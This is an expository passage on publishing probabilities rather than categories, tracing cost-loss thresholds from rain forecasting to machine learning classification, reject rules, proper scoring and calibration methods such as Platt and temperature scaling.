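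Later forecasts from numerical models follow the same pattern. Richardson found that, for rain five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02, a single model run gave no benefit to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble's probabilities helped a much wider range of users. ECMWF's *Decisions decisions* reports that the ensemble is worth more than the centre's high-resolution single forecast at every ratio.

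### Testing the case for publishing the number

The argument for giving the public probabilities rests on four premises.

1. Users have different cost-loss ratios.
2. They know their own ratios well enough to choose a threshold.
3. The probabilities they receive are calibrated.
4. They act on the numbers sensibly.

If all four are true, probabilities serve every user at least as well as a yes-or-no forecast, and most users better.

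The ratios Richardson lists for different users are all low, but the highest is more than ten times the lowest. If a weather service replaced the probabilities with a single low cut-off, it would give some of these users poor advice.

People may not know their costs. Few could say what getting wet costs them, and protection often prevents only part of the damage. Richardson shows that the model can handle both problems. If protection is incomplete, C/L becomes the cost of protecting divided by the part of the loss that protection prevents. If the consequences are not financial, a user can find the probability at which acting and not acting seem equally good, and use that as the threshold. People who dread a large loss will choose a threshold lower than C/L, which is reasonable for them. Carter mentions businesses with limited capital, which may protect more often than the long-run average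 would justify because a run of bad luck could ruin them.

A threshold can also change from day to day. Wilks and a colleague modelled the irrigation of a lettuce crop over 62 days. Whether a given chance of rain justified leaving the field dry depended on the soil moisture, the age of the plants and the forecast for the following day. Finding the threshold therefore takes far more work than dividing C by L. But a forecaster who says only "rain" hasn't done that work either, and knows less about the lettuce than the farmer. So the premise only has to hold in a weak form, that users know more about their own costs than the forecaster does.

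Poor calibration can lead users to spend more than they need to. In Philadelphia, rain followed only 83 percent of the 90 percent forecasts. A user with a ratio of 0.9 who took the probabilities at face value would have spent 265, slightly more than the 262 for never protecting. The Weather Channel's 20 percent forecasts were less well calibrated, since rain followed only 5.5 percent of them. Someone with a ratio of 0.1 would have protected every time, at a cost of 10 cents per dollar at risk, when accepting the risk would have cost 5.5 cents. Murphy acknowledged that unreliable probabilities can be worth less to some users than the base rate or a categorical forecast, but his real and hypothetical examples indicated that moderate unreliability rarely changes how the three rank.

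Users who have a record of past forecasts can also correct the numbers themselves. Wilks describes a method that Epstein published in 1966, when the nationwide forecasts were new. Epstein gave a stated probability as much weight as ten observed cases, then added the real cases as they came in. For Philadelphia's 90 percent forecasts, with 34 rains on 41 occasions, this gives

(10 × 0.90 + 34) / (10 + 41) = 0.84

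The user with a ratio of 0.9 would now know not to protect after such a forecast.

### Do people decide better with probabilities?

People can turn a probability into a plain answer by choosing a threshold, but they can't recover the probability from "no rain". This is a reply to the most common objection to publishing probabilities, which is that people want a plain answer because in the end they either take an umbrella or leave it at home. A forecast can also give both, with the plain answer first.

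Plain answers have a further problem when the stakes are high. The builder is right to cover the concrete on 681 occasions, but no rain falls on 441 of them. If an adviser told him to cover it each time without giving a probability, 65 percent of the warnings would look like false alarms, and he might well stop listening. Given a forecast of 20 percent, he would have expected most of those days to be dry.

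In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide over a series of trials whether to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid, whose false alarm rate differed between groups. Slightly lowering that rate did not significantly affect the quality of their decisions. Adding the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

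This is direct evidence against the idea that numbers only confuse people who have to act. LeClerc, in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, also cites a small body of research in which non-experts used probabilities in weather forecasts effectively. In the experiments, however, participants knew their costs because the experimenters set them, so the results are only weak evidence of how well people judge their own thresholds. Participants also made the same decision repeatedly, which gave them practice that someone planning a wedding does not get. An average improvement does not mean that everyone benefits equally, which is why Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, studied the effect of cognitive and demographic differences.

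Without probabilities, careful users have to guess how much caution to add, and they can easily add too much. Carter calculated what would happen if airports always prepared for cloud one category lower than the forecast. For five-hour forecasts at Seattle, this raised expenses from 10.9 to 13.2 percent of the protectable losses, while using the probabilities lowered them to 10.3 percent. The exact figures depend on Carter's table of aviation costs.

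Weather services are still arguing for probability forecasts. Ken Mylne of the UK Met Office reviewed 25 years of research on the subject and concluded that such forecasts can better inform decisions, according to WMO's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* (2026). In the Met Office's article of the same title, he says that forecasters have often treated ensembles as a supplement to a single model run.

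### The same threshold in machine learning

Machine learning researchers use the same rule under the name cost-sensitive classification. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table with a cost for each combination of predicted and actual category, and derives the probability above which a program should predict "positive". Let F be the extra cost of a false alarm compared with correctly doing nothing, and M the extra cost of a miss compared with correctly acting. The threshold is

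F / (F + M)

In the builder's case, a false alarm costs C more than doing nothing on a dry day, and a miss costs L − C more than protecting on a wet day. These add up to L, so the threshold is C/L. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, so the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent.

Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms aim for the highest accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 50 percent. Carter had assumed the same threshold for categorical weather forecasts. It suits people for whom a false alarm is as bad as a miss, which is rarely the case in detecting fraud or diagnosing disease.

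Even one user may need many thresholds. In Elkan's example, a bank that refuses a card payment gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate, because the customer is annoyed. If the bank approves the payment, it loses the whole amount if it was fraudulent and earns 2 percent of it otherwise. The bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15 percent, but a $1,000 payment when the chance is above about 4 percent, so a single list of "fraud" and "not fraud" labels would not work for both.

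A common alternative is to change the training data. Elkan proves that to make an algorithm with a 50 percent threshold behave as if its threshold were 10 percent, one should keep one in nine of the negative examples (0.1/0.9). He argues, however, that this has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. He recommends training on the original data and applying the threshold to the estimated probabilities afterwards. Then, if the costs change, only the threshold needs to change.

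As with rain forecasts, the calculated threshold is right only if the probabilities are calibrated. If they are not, a developer can still find a good threshold by trying several on past cases and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, includes a tool for this and demonstrates it on credit decisions and card fraud. However, the developer has to repeat the search whenever the costs change. Silva Filho and colleagues therefore prefer to calibrate the probabilities once, so that each user can then calculate a threshold from the costs alone.

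## Why machine learning reported categories

A user can apply a cost-loss threshold only if a program supplies a probability, but for decades machine learning researchers mostly published predicted categories and error rates. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, attributes this in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) to the field having grown up "somewhat independently" of statistics. His explanation is plausible, but the two traditions had very early contact. A meteorologist who had studied probability forecasts worked on one of the first learning machines, which forecast rain.

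### The Adaline rain forecasts

Around 1960, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University developed the Adaline ("adaptive linear neuron"), a forerunner of today's neural networks. Michael Hu used several Adalines to forecast "fair" or "rain", and in 1964 he and Halbert Root published a paper on such forecasts for San Francisco. Their system gave only a category, although Root had concluded in an earlier study that experienced San Francisco forecasters could give useful probabilities of rain. Stallard lists that study as a paper of June 1962, "Probability Statements in Weather Forecasting".

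McGahan and Treado, two American officers, describe Hu's first version, from 1963, in their thesis *Pattern Recognition and Classification Using Adaptive Linear Neuron Devices* (1964). Hu divided a map of surface pressure over about 500,000 square miles into 48 regions and coded the pressure in each as one of ten levels. The results were "comparable" with those of human forecasters, but the thesis gives no figures or base rate, so this is weak evidence of skill.

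An Adaline multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds up the results:

s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

A final component, the quantizer, turns the sum, s, into +1 if positive and −1 if negative. One training method, which McGahan and Treado call minimum square error, compares s with a target after each example and changes every weight by the same amount, up or down, to bring s closer. Suppose an Adaline has 17 weights, all its inputs are +1 or −1, the target is +1 and s is 0.2. Changing each weight by 0.8/17, or about 0.047, in the right direction raises s by 0.8, to the target. Smaller steps work better when the examples conflict, because the weights then settle near an average instead of following the latest example.

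That average is a probability in disguise. If 60 percent of the days with a certain map turn out rainy, the targets for that map average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In general, the sum with the smallest expected squared error is

s = 2p − 1

where p is the chance of rain, so p = (1 + s)/2. This is the regression that meteorologists called REEP, with rain coded as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. It has REEP's faults too, since s can fall outside the range from −1 to +1. But an Adaline trained this way on enough maps had a rough probability of rain inside it, and the quantizer discarded it.

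McGahan and Treado describe the quantizer's output as "a binary digit, or logical decision", and most of the uses they discuss needed one. Stanford students trained an Adaline to balance a pendulum on a motorised cart, where the motor had to run either left or right. Another system turned speech into typewritten words, so it had to choose which word to print. Nilsson (1964), in *Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements*, a research proposal from the Stanford Research Institute, likewise calls the field one of "trainable pattern classifying machines". These engineers treated weather forecasting as another pattern classification problem. Stallard blamed fear of criticism for human forecasters' habit of saying "rain" or "no rain" outright, but that cannot explain why a quantizer gave a binary output.

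### Characters and error rates

McGahan and Treado's own experiments were on handwriting. Five people each wrote the ten digits once, and the officers converted each digit into a grid of 49 squares. They trained four Adalines on each of the 50 patterns four times. The Adalines' combined outputs formed a code for each digit, and after training the machine classified all 50 patterns correctly, though a test on training examples proves little about new handwriting. The task matters here because each pattern had a right answer, the digit its writer had intended, and a careful person could usually see it.

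When a program reads a clearly written 7, the probability that the digit is a 7 is nearly 100 percent, so reporting only "7" leaves out almost nothing. Rain is often less certain. If the Philadelphia forecasters had predicted "rain" whenever their probability for 12 to 24 hours ahead was at least 50 percent, they would have been right on 1,288 of 1,462 occasions, or 88 percent. Nobody could have known the outcome on the other 12 percent from the maps available, so those errors would not have been due to carelessness.

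Researchers in pattern recognition also aimed to minimize the error rate. If a program names category k, the chance that it is wrong is 1 − pₖ, where pₖ is that category's probability. Naming the most probable category therefore gives the lowest error rate. This requires knowing which category is most probable, but not how probable it is.

Error rates were also less misleading for character recognition than for tornado forecasting. With ten digits in equal numbers, always answering "1" is right only 10 percent of the time, so a program could not score well as Finley did, by giving the same answer nearly every time.

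### Chow's rule for refusing

Character recognition also produced one of the best arguments for keeping the probabilities. In 1957 C. K. Chow treated it as a decision problem in which a machine may refuse to classify a smudged character, so that a person can look at it instead. Suppose an error costs 1, a refusal costs t, and a correct answer costs nothing. If the most probable category has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. The machine should therefore answer only when

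p ≥ 1 − t

With two categories, the larger probability is at least 50 percent, so refusing to choose a category is worthwhile only if the penalty for refusing is less than half the penalty for an error.

The Philadelphia forecasts show how refusing to choose between "rain" and "no rain" can help. If refusing is a fifth as bad as making an error, the office should say "rain" when the probability of rain is 80 percent or more, "no rain" when it is 20 percent or less, and nothing definite in between.

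| | Answers | Errors | Error rate | Refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 1,462 | 174 | 11.9% | 0 | 174 |
| Follows Chow's rule | 1,229.5 | 89 | 7.2% | 232.5 | 135.5 |

The office would refuse on 16 percent of the occasions and avoid almost half the errors. (The half comes from Stallard's practice of splitting some forecasts between groups.)

In 1970 Chow showed that the way refusals change with the threshold t also determines the error rate. If raising t from 0.20 to 0.21 leads the machine to answer 1,000 more cases, each has a 20 to 21 percent chance of being wrong, so about 205 will be errors. Adding up such steps gives the error rate without anyone checking the answers. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated. For the Philadelphia answers under Chow's rule, the stated probabilities imply about 78 errors, but there were 89.

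The Adaline had a cruder form of refusal. McGahan and Treado recommended a "dead zone" around zero, within which the quantizer gives neither +1 nor −1. They wanted it partly because electrical components drift, but it also meant that the machine gave no answer when the sum was close to the boundary. So even in the early 1960s engineers saw a use for knowing which cases were close, though they mostly used that knowledge inside the machine and did not pass it on to users.

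### Theories of learning without chance

Some of the theory behind learning machines assumed that outcomes involve no chance. McGahan and Treado describe three other ways to train an Adaline, which leave the weights unchanged once s is far enough on the correct side of zero. Mathematicians had proved that these methods find weights that classify every example correctly if such weights exist. Weather records rarely meet that condition. If the same coded map precedes rain on one day and sunshine on another, no weights can classify both days correctly, and someone has to stop the training at an arbitrary point.

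Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which founded the mathematical study of what computers can learn efficiently, made a similar assumption in its basic model. Some exact rule determines every label, and the learner has to find a rule that is nearly always right. In a simple version, the learner considers N possible rules, one of which is correct, and keeps any rule that fits all the examples. A rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases survives m independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. To keep the chance that any such bad rule survives below δ, it is enough to have

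m ≥ (1/ε) ln(N/δ)

With a million rules, and both ε and δ set at 1 percent, 1,843 examples are enough.

The argument works only if the correct rule fits every example. If the best rule for rain has a 30 percent chance of being wrong each day, it has less than a 0.1 percent chance of being right 20 days in a row, and a learner that discards every rule after one error will soon have none left. Theorists knew this, and in 1990 Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire published a version of the theory for "probabilistic concepts", in which the same input can have different labels, and gave weather prediction as an example.

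The preference for categories predates Valiant's theory, since Hu's Adalines were already producing them two decades earlier. The theory probably made the preference seem more natural, because it assumes that every case has a correct label, which leaves no obvious way to express a 30 percent chance.

### Vapnik's advice and the support vector machine

In the 1990s Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, explicitly defended the preference for categories. He advised researchers with limited data to solve their problem directly rather than solve a more general one first. Deciding whether a probability is above 50 percent is easier than estimating it. If the true probability is 90 percent and a program estimates 60, the estimate is poor but the program still chooses the best category.

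Vapnik and his colleagues developed the support vector machine, one of the most popular classifiers of the following decade. Like an Adaline, it calculates a score and uses its sign as the category. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that the score is a signed distance from the boundary between the categories, not a probability.

The formula used in training explains why. With y equal to +1 or −1 for the true category, the penalty, known as hinge loss, is the larger of 0 and 1 − ys. For scores between −1 and +1, the expected penalty when the positive category has probability p is

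p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 + s) = 1 + s(1 − 2p)

If p is above 50 percent, the expected hinge loss is smallest at s = +1, whether p is 51 or 99 percent. Converting s into a forecast f = (1 + s)/2 makes the loss exactly twice the absolute-error score. That score gave forecasters a reason to say 0 or 100 percent, and hinge loss likewise pushes a learning program's output toward s = -1 or +1.

Some classifiers from that tradition work differently. In the online discussion of Harrell's essay, Jake Oaknin cited work by Tong Zhang to argue that AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers, in effect estimates probabilities, although its designers wanted categories. He added that support vector machines do not estimate probabilities. The table, which gives the score with the lowest expected penalty under four training formulas, supports his account.

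| Chance of the positive category | Squared error (Adaline) | Exponential loss (AdaBoost) | Logarithmic loss (logistic regression) | Hinge loss (support vector machine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 1.47 | 2.94 | 1 |

One can work backwards from the score to the probability with any of the first three formulas, but not with hinge loss, because its scores are all the same. Harrell at first answered that a method with a yes-or-no output cannot yield a probability. He then accepted Oaknin's point for algorithms that also provide a continuous score, though he found them very indirect compared with estimating the probability from the start. The table describes an ideal program with unlimited data and flexibility. Real support vector machines fall short of that ideal, so their scores do vary, and researchers later found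 methods, such as Platt scaling, to convert those scores into approximate probabilities.

Vapnik's advice is sound if people need only the category. But the bank in Elkan's example needs a different threshold for each size of payment, and a program that has learned only where the chance of fraud crosses 50 percent is no use at other thresholds. The bank needs the probability itself, even though the 50 percent boundary is easier to learn.

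### Trained on a proper score, ranked by accuracy

Many machine learning researchers did work with probabilities. Logistic regression produces them directly, and so do Bayesian classifiers, which start from the base rate of each category and update it on the evidence. (Silva Filho and colleagues name naive Bayes, the simplest kind, as an example of poor calibration.)

Speech recognition depended on probabilities from the 1970s. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM had a computer look for the sequence of words with the highest value of

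P(words) × P(sound given the words)

The first factor comes from a language model, which estimates how likely each word is to follow the ones before it. Jelinek and his colleagues judged language models by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average logarithmic score in bits. A model that averages 7 bits per word has a perplexity of 128, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 128 equally likely words. Researchers still usually judged the finished recogniser by the share of words it got wrong.

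By the early 1990s, neural network researchers knew that their classifiers could also estimate probabilities. In 1991 Michael Richard and Richard Lippmann showed that a network trained on category labels with squared error or cross-entropy estimates the probability of each category, if it is flexible enough and has enough data. Cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score with its sign set so that lower is better, became the usual choice for training classifiers.

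Machine learning researchers had a practical reason to train networks on the logarithmic score even when they cared only about accuracy. Training makes many small changes to a network's weights, in the direction that improves the score. Suppose a network gives the correct one of two categories a probability of 40 percent. A small change that raises this to 45 percent leaves the answer wrong, so accuracy does not change, but the logarithmic score improves from 1.32 to 1.15 bits.

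The best-known result of this kind came from the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained their network, which gave each category a probability, to make its average logarithmic score as low as possible. The organisers counted a photograph as correct if the right category was among a program's five guesses, regardless of how probable the program had rated it. The network became famous for failing on only 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

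Two programs can have the same accuracy but give very different probabilities. Suppose each gets 90 percent of yes-or-no questions right, but one always gives its answer a probability of 90 percent and the other always gives 99.9 percent.

| Stated probability | Accuracy | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99.9% | 90% | 1.00 bits |

The two programs tie on a list ranked by accuracy, even though the second program's logarithmic score is no better than that of a forecaster who always says 50 percent.

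The organisers of shared tests chose accuracy, but their reasons are harder to establish. Accuracy is convenient because any program can be scored on it, even one that gives no probabilities, and outsiders understand it without explanation. The logarithmic score becomes infinite if a program even once gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs. Once results on a test have been published, a researcher who reports a different measure cannot easily show that a new method beats the old ones, so the choice of accuracy tends to last.

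The preference for categories therefore had more to do with reporting than with modelling. The nature of the early tasks and the aim of making few errors seem to be the most important causes, because both were present from the start. Valiant's theory and the support vector machine came too late to have started the habit, though shared tests could keep it going after networks were routinely producing probabilities.

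### The case against accuracy

In 1998 the machine learning researchers Foster Provost, Tom Fawcett and Ron Kohavi criticized the practice of ranking classifiers by accuracy in *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*. They argued that it makes sense only if every kind of error is equally serious and the categories are as common in use as in the test. Researchers who used standard datasets seldom knew whether either condition held.

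The effect of the base rate is easy to calculate. Suppose classifier A catches 90 percent of frauds and flags 10 percent of honest payments, while classifier B catches 60 percent of frauds and flags 2 percent of honest payments.

| Share of payments that are fraudulent | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% | 79% |

B ranks above A if fewer than about 21 percent of the payments in the test are fraudulent, and A ranks above B otherwise. A test with equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments may therefore rank the two classifiers in the wrong order for a real bank.

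Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi found that on standard datasets one classifier was seldom better than the others at every trade-off between missed frauds and false alarms. Had one been better throughout, that could have justified comparing classifiers by accuracy. They recommended using a ROC curve instead, which plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold moves.

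Meteorologists would have recognised the complaint, but the ROC curve is a different remedy from theirs. It depends only on how a program ranks the cases. If someone squares all the program's probabilities, turning 90 percent into 81 and 30 percent into 9, the order stays the same and so does the curve. The curve therefore allows for users who weigh errors differently, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities are right, even though those users would apply their thresholds to them.

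### The exchange over Harrell's essay

Harrell makes the more basic objection that a classifier combines a prediction with a decision, and so takes the decision away from the people who know the consequences of errors. Doctors often tell him that they need a yes-or-no answer because they must eventually act. He replies that the best decision may be "no decision; get more data", or a low dose that the doctor can change later. A company that can afford to send n advertisements should rank its customers by their probability of buying and write to the top n, without classifying anyone.

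Harrell also objects to how researchers treat rare categories. With 1,000 sick people and a million healthy ones, a classifier that calls everyone healthy is right 99.9 percent of the time. To get a more useful classifier, researchers often discard healthy cases until the two groups are equal in size. He says that a classifier trained this way will not apply to the real population and must be retrained, while a logistic regression needs a change only to its constant term.

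Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people gives a patient a 90 percent chance of disease, or odds of 9 to 1. If healthy people outnumber sick ones by 1,000 to 1 in the full population, the odds become 9 to 1,000 and the chance about 0.9 percent. This correction works for any classifier with calibrated probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues give an equivalent rule for the threshold. If r is the ratio of positives to negatives in training and r′ is the ratio in use, the threshold should be r/(r + r′), which is 99.9 percent here. So Harrell's criticism is right about programs that output only a category, but too sweeping as a criticism of all classifiers.

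Two other claims in the essay need correcting. Harrell writes that the US Weather Service has "always" phrased rain forecasts as probabilities, but the nationwide programme began only in 1965, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*. The correction helps his case, since it shows that a profession used to categories could change. He also calls the share of correct classifications an improper score, although by the usual definition it is proper but not strictly proper. His practical complaint still holds, because scoring by accuracy gives forecasters no incentive to state the right probability.

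David Rosen gave the most effective reply. He pointed out that in machine learning the term "classification problem" usually means only that the thing to predict is a category. The goal may still be to estimate probabilities, which is called "probabilistic" or "soft" classification. In that sense, it is correct to call logistic regression a classification method. Another commenter, an analytical chemist, distinguished classifiers by whether they output a category, a score or a probability, with each type of output giving more information than the one before.

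Harrell still disagreed, answering that to classify something is to put it into a class, and that "imprecise language causes imprecise thinking." Rosen then suggested "decision" as a less ambiguous word for the final choice, such as taking an umbrella. Harrell broadly agreed, but added that someone who takes an umbrella is only acting as if it will rain and has not concluded that it will.

Rosen is right about usage, so a program called a "classifier" may still produce probabilities. But his reply doesn't address how researchers report results. A researcher can train a soft classifier and publish only its error rate, as the ImageNet results show.

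### When a category is enough

Harrell himself recommends categories when the inputs practically determine the outcome, so that repeating the experiment would give almost the same result, and when each category makes up roughly 30 to 70 percent of cases. His main example is character recognition, where the user may have no time to consider close calls. This example may need qualifying, because a machine using Chow's rule can set the close calls aside and classify the rest without taking up the user's time.

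More generally, a probability is useful only if someone would act differently after seeing it. Nobody would if it is always close to 0 or 100 percent, or if all users have the same costs, the designer knows them, and the program already applies the right threshold, as with the motor on the pendulum cart. A probability is useful in a rain forecast for a whole city because the raisin grower and the road-gritting crew need different thresholds.

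Lack of time is a harder case. Steve Pitts, writing in the discussion from a general doctor's point of view, said that without some immediate classification "you drown in uncertainty." When he was too busy to fetch the ultrasound machine, he wanted to know whether the patient had a gallstone. Harrell replied that the right decision can change from day to day, since a doctor would admit fewer patients when the hospital is overflowing. He conceded, though, that there isn't time to do everything optimally. A default answer with the probability beside it would serve both of them, if the default threshold suits most patients.

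Categories can also keep some of the information if their probability ranges are public. Loveday and colleagues describe an Australian thunderstorm outlook for emergency services with three categories. "Nil" means a chance below 9.5 percent, "possible" means 9.5 to 29.5 percent, and "likely" means anything higher. An emergency manager who knows these ranges will understand that "likely" can mean a chance below 50 percent.

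Categories can distort the probabilities they are based on. Over most of the Australian tropics in summer, forecasters raised the stated chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30 percent whenever the chance of rain was above 34 percent. This put a thunderstorm icon on the public forecast.

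## Calibration in machine learning, and why calibration alone is not enough

A user can apply a cost-loss threshold directly to a program's probabilities only if those probabilities are calibrated, and many classifiers' are not. Around 2000, machine learning researchers began correcting them with methods much like those meteorologists used on weather models. Calibration later became a research goal in its own right. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, so a low calibration error is poor evidence that a classifier is good.

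### Refinement

The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg helped extend the subject beyond meteorology. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983), they compare two people who give a chance of rain every day, but add that the forecasters could just as well be economists or doctors. Machine learning papers often cite DeGroot and Fienberg for the reliability diagram, although meteorologists had already used it for years.

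They also proposed a way to rank calibrated forecasters, which they called refinement. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Forecaster A says 10 percent on half the days and 90 percent on the others, forecaster B says 30 or 70 percent equally often, and both are calibrated. Anyone who hears A's forecasts can imitate B without looking at the sky. When A says 90 percent, the imitator says 70 percent three times out of four and 30 percent otherwise, and when A says 10 percent, he does the reverse. Rain then follows his 70 percent forecasts this often:

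0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%

Nobody can recover A's forecasts from B's in this way. A is therefore more refined, and does better under every strictly proper score. For some pairs of calibrated forecasters, neither is more refined, and different strictly proper scores can rank them differently. DeGroot and Fienberg also proved that any strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. Bröcker later extended this result to events with more than two categories.

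### Platt scaling

Support vector machines needed help most, because they give a score and no probability. Platt (1999) trained the machine as usual, then fitted an S-shaped curve to its scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−w(s − m))

Here s is the score, m is the score at which the probability is 50 percent, and w sets how steeply the curve rises. With w = 2 and m = 0.5, a score of 1.5 becomes 88 percent and a score of −1 becomes 5 percent. This is logistic regression with the score as its only predictor, much as model output statistics (MOS) uses a weather model's output as predictors.

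Platt could have trained a similar classifier on the logarithmic score to give probabilities from the start. But it would have lost an advantage of the support vector machine, which needs to keep only some of its training examples to classify new cases.

If the scores separate the two categories perfectly, the best-fitting curve becomes infinitely steep and every probability becomes 0 or 100 percent. Platt prevented this by softening the outcomes before fitting the curve. According to *Probability Calibration Trees*, he replaced the usual 1 and 0 with

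(N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) for positives and 1 / (N₋ + 2) for negatives

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 8 positives and 18 negatives, the targets are 0.9 and 0.05.

### Different classifiers, different errors

Naive Bayes classifiers give probabilities, but they treat every piece of evidence as independent. Suppose half of all emails are spam, and the words "free" and "prize" always appear together and do so three times as often in spam as in other email. An email with both words has 3 to 1 odds of being spam, a probability of 75 percent. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice and gets 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

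Zadrozny and Elkan wanted calibrated probabilities for decisions whose costs vary from case to case, like the bank's card payments. *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers* (2001) compared ten corrections on data from a 1998 data-mining contest. Histogram binning, which replaces each predicted probability with the observed frequency in its group, significantly improved naive Bayes. In 2002 they used isotonic regression, the method behind CORP reliability diagrams. For problems with several categories, they corrected each category's probability separately and rescaled the results to add up to 1.

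In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on many kinds of classifier. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, gave probabilities too close to the middle. Naive Bayes gave probabilities too close to 0 and 100 percent, while neural networks were well calibrated. Platt scaling suited underconfident classifiers such as boosted trees. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that it fits overconfident classifiers poorly, can make them worse, and distorts probabilities that are already calibrated.

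*Beta calibration* (2017) introduced a more flexible curve. If s is the classifier's probability, the corrected odds are

e^c × s^a / (1 − s)^b

where a, b and c are the numbers to fit. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the probabilities stay as they were. With a = b = ½ and c = 0, the correction takes the square root of the odds, so 90 percent (9 to 1) becomes 75 percent (3 to 1), exactly what the spam example needs.

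The 2005 results are no longer a safe guide to which classifiers need correcting. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) compares 21 classifiers on 30 yes-or-no tasks. Naive Bayes still ranked last for calibration, but a standard neural network was also near the bottom. Of two popular programs for boosted trees, XGBoost was significantly miscalibrated in 97 percent of test runs and CatBoost in 40 percent. Developers have to check the particular model they use, since even closely related methods can differ this much.

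### Temperature scaling

Neural networks grew much larger after 2005, and their calibration changed. An influential 2017 paper by Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were more accurate than older, shallower ones but often badly overconfident, as Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) recount in *h-calibration*.

This is surprising, because most of these networks learn by minimising the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. But a strictly proper score favours the true probabilities only on average over new cases, and a network learns from a fixed set of examples. Once a large network classifies almost all of them correctly, it can keep improving its score on them by moving the probabilities of its predicted classes towards 100 percent. Those probabilities will then be too high on new cases. Huang and colleagues list such overfitting among the likely causes.

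Guo and colleagues recommended a very simple correction called temperature scaling. A network first calculates a raw score zⱼ for each category j, then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T first:

pⱼ = e^(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ e^(zₖ/T)

T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a larger T makes them less extreme. If the scores for cat, dog and horse are 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 84, 11 and 4 percent with T = 1, and 63, 23 and 14 percent with T = 2. The developer chooses the T with the best logarithmic score on examples that the network did not train on. The category with the highest score always keeps the highest probability, so changing T cannot change the accuracy.

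With two categories, applying a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. Suppose a network sorts 160 photographs into cats and dogs, and assigns each answer odds of either 81 to 1 or 4 to 1.

| Stated probability | Photographs | Right | Share right | Probability with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.8% | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 60 | 40 | 67% | 67% |

The correction makes the network perfectly calibrated and lowers its Brier score from 0.151 to 0.140, while its accuracy stays at 81 percent. It rarely works this well on real networks, because adjusting one number cannot fix errors that differ between categories. For example, if a network gives "dog" too much probability relative to other categories, changing the temperature does not remove that bias.

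Matthias Minderer and colleagues also qualified the 2017 finding in 2021, when they found that some of the newest image networks were both very accurate and well calibrated. An accurate network therefore need not be overconfident. Researchers have also tried to prevent overconfidence during training, for example by penalising extreme probabilities. This requires retraining the network, and Huang and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether it works.

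### Expected calibration error

Most of these studies report a calibration error, usually the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a researcher sorts the cases into groups by the probability that the classifier gave its answer, often ten or fifteen groups of equal width. In group k, let nₖ be the number of cases, aₖ the share the classifier got right and cₖ its average stated probability. With N cases in all,

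ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) |aₖ − cₖ|

For the cat and dog photographs, this is

(100 × |0.900 − 0.988| + 60 × |0.667 − 0.800|) / 160 = 0.105

so the stated probabilities are wrong by 10.5 percentage points on average. Murphy's calibration term squares the gaps instead, which gives 0.011, the amount by which the correction improved the Brier score.

The same calculation gives about 1.2 percentage points for the Philadelphia forecasts of rain 12 to 24 hours ahead. If the occasions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have had an average error of about 1.9 points by chance alone. Without the number of cases in each group, a reader cannot tell whether a calibration error of 2 points comes from the classifier or from chance in a small test set.

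The choice of groups matters as much as it does for reliability diagrams. Huang and colleagues warn that the same classifier can have a calibration error of zero with one set of groups and a large error with another.

The usual ECE also considers only the category to which the classifier gives the highest probability. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 patients a 60 percent chance of flu, a 40 percent chance of a cold and no chance of pneumonia. If 60 have flu and 40 have pneumonia, the ECE is zero. Silva Filho and colleagues note that later researchers do not always realise how much weaker this kind of calibration is than calibration for every category.

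### Rain on alternate days

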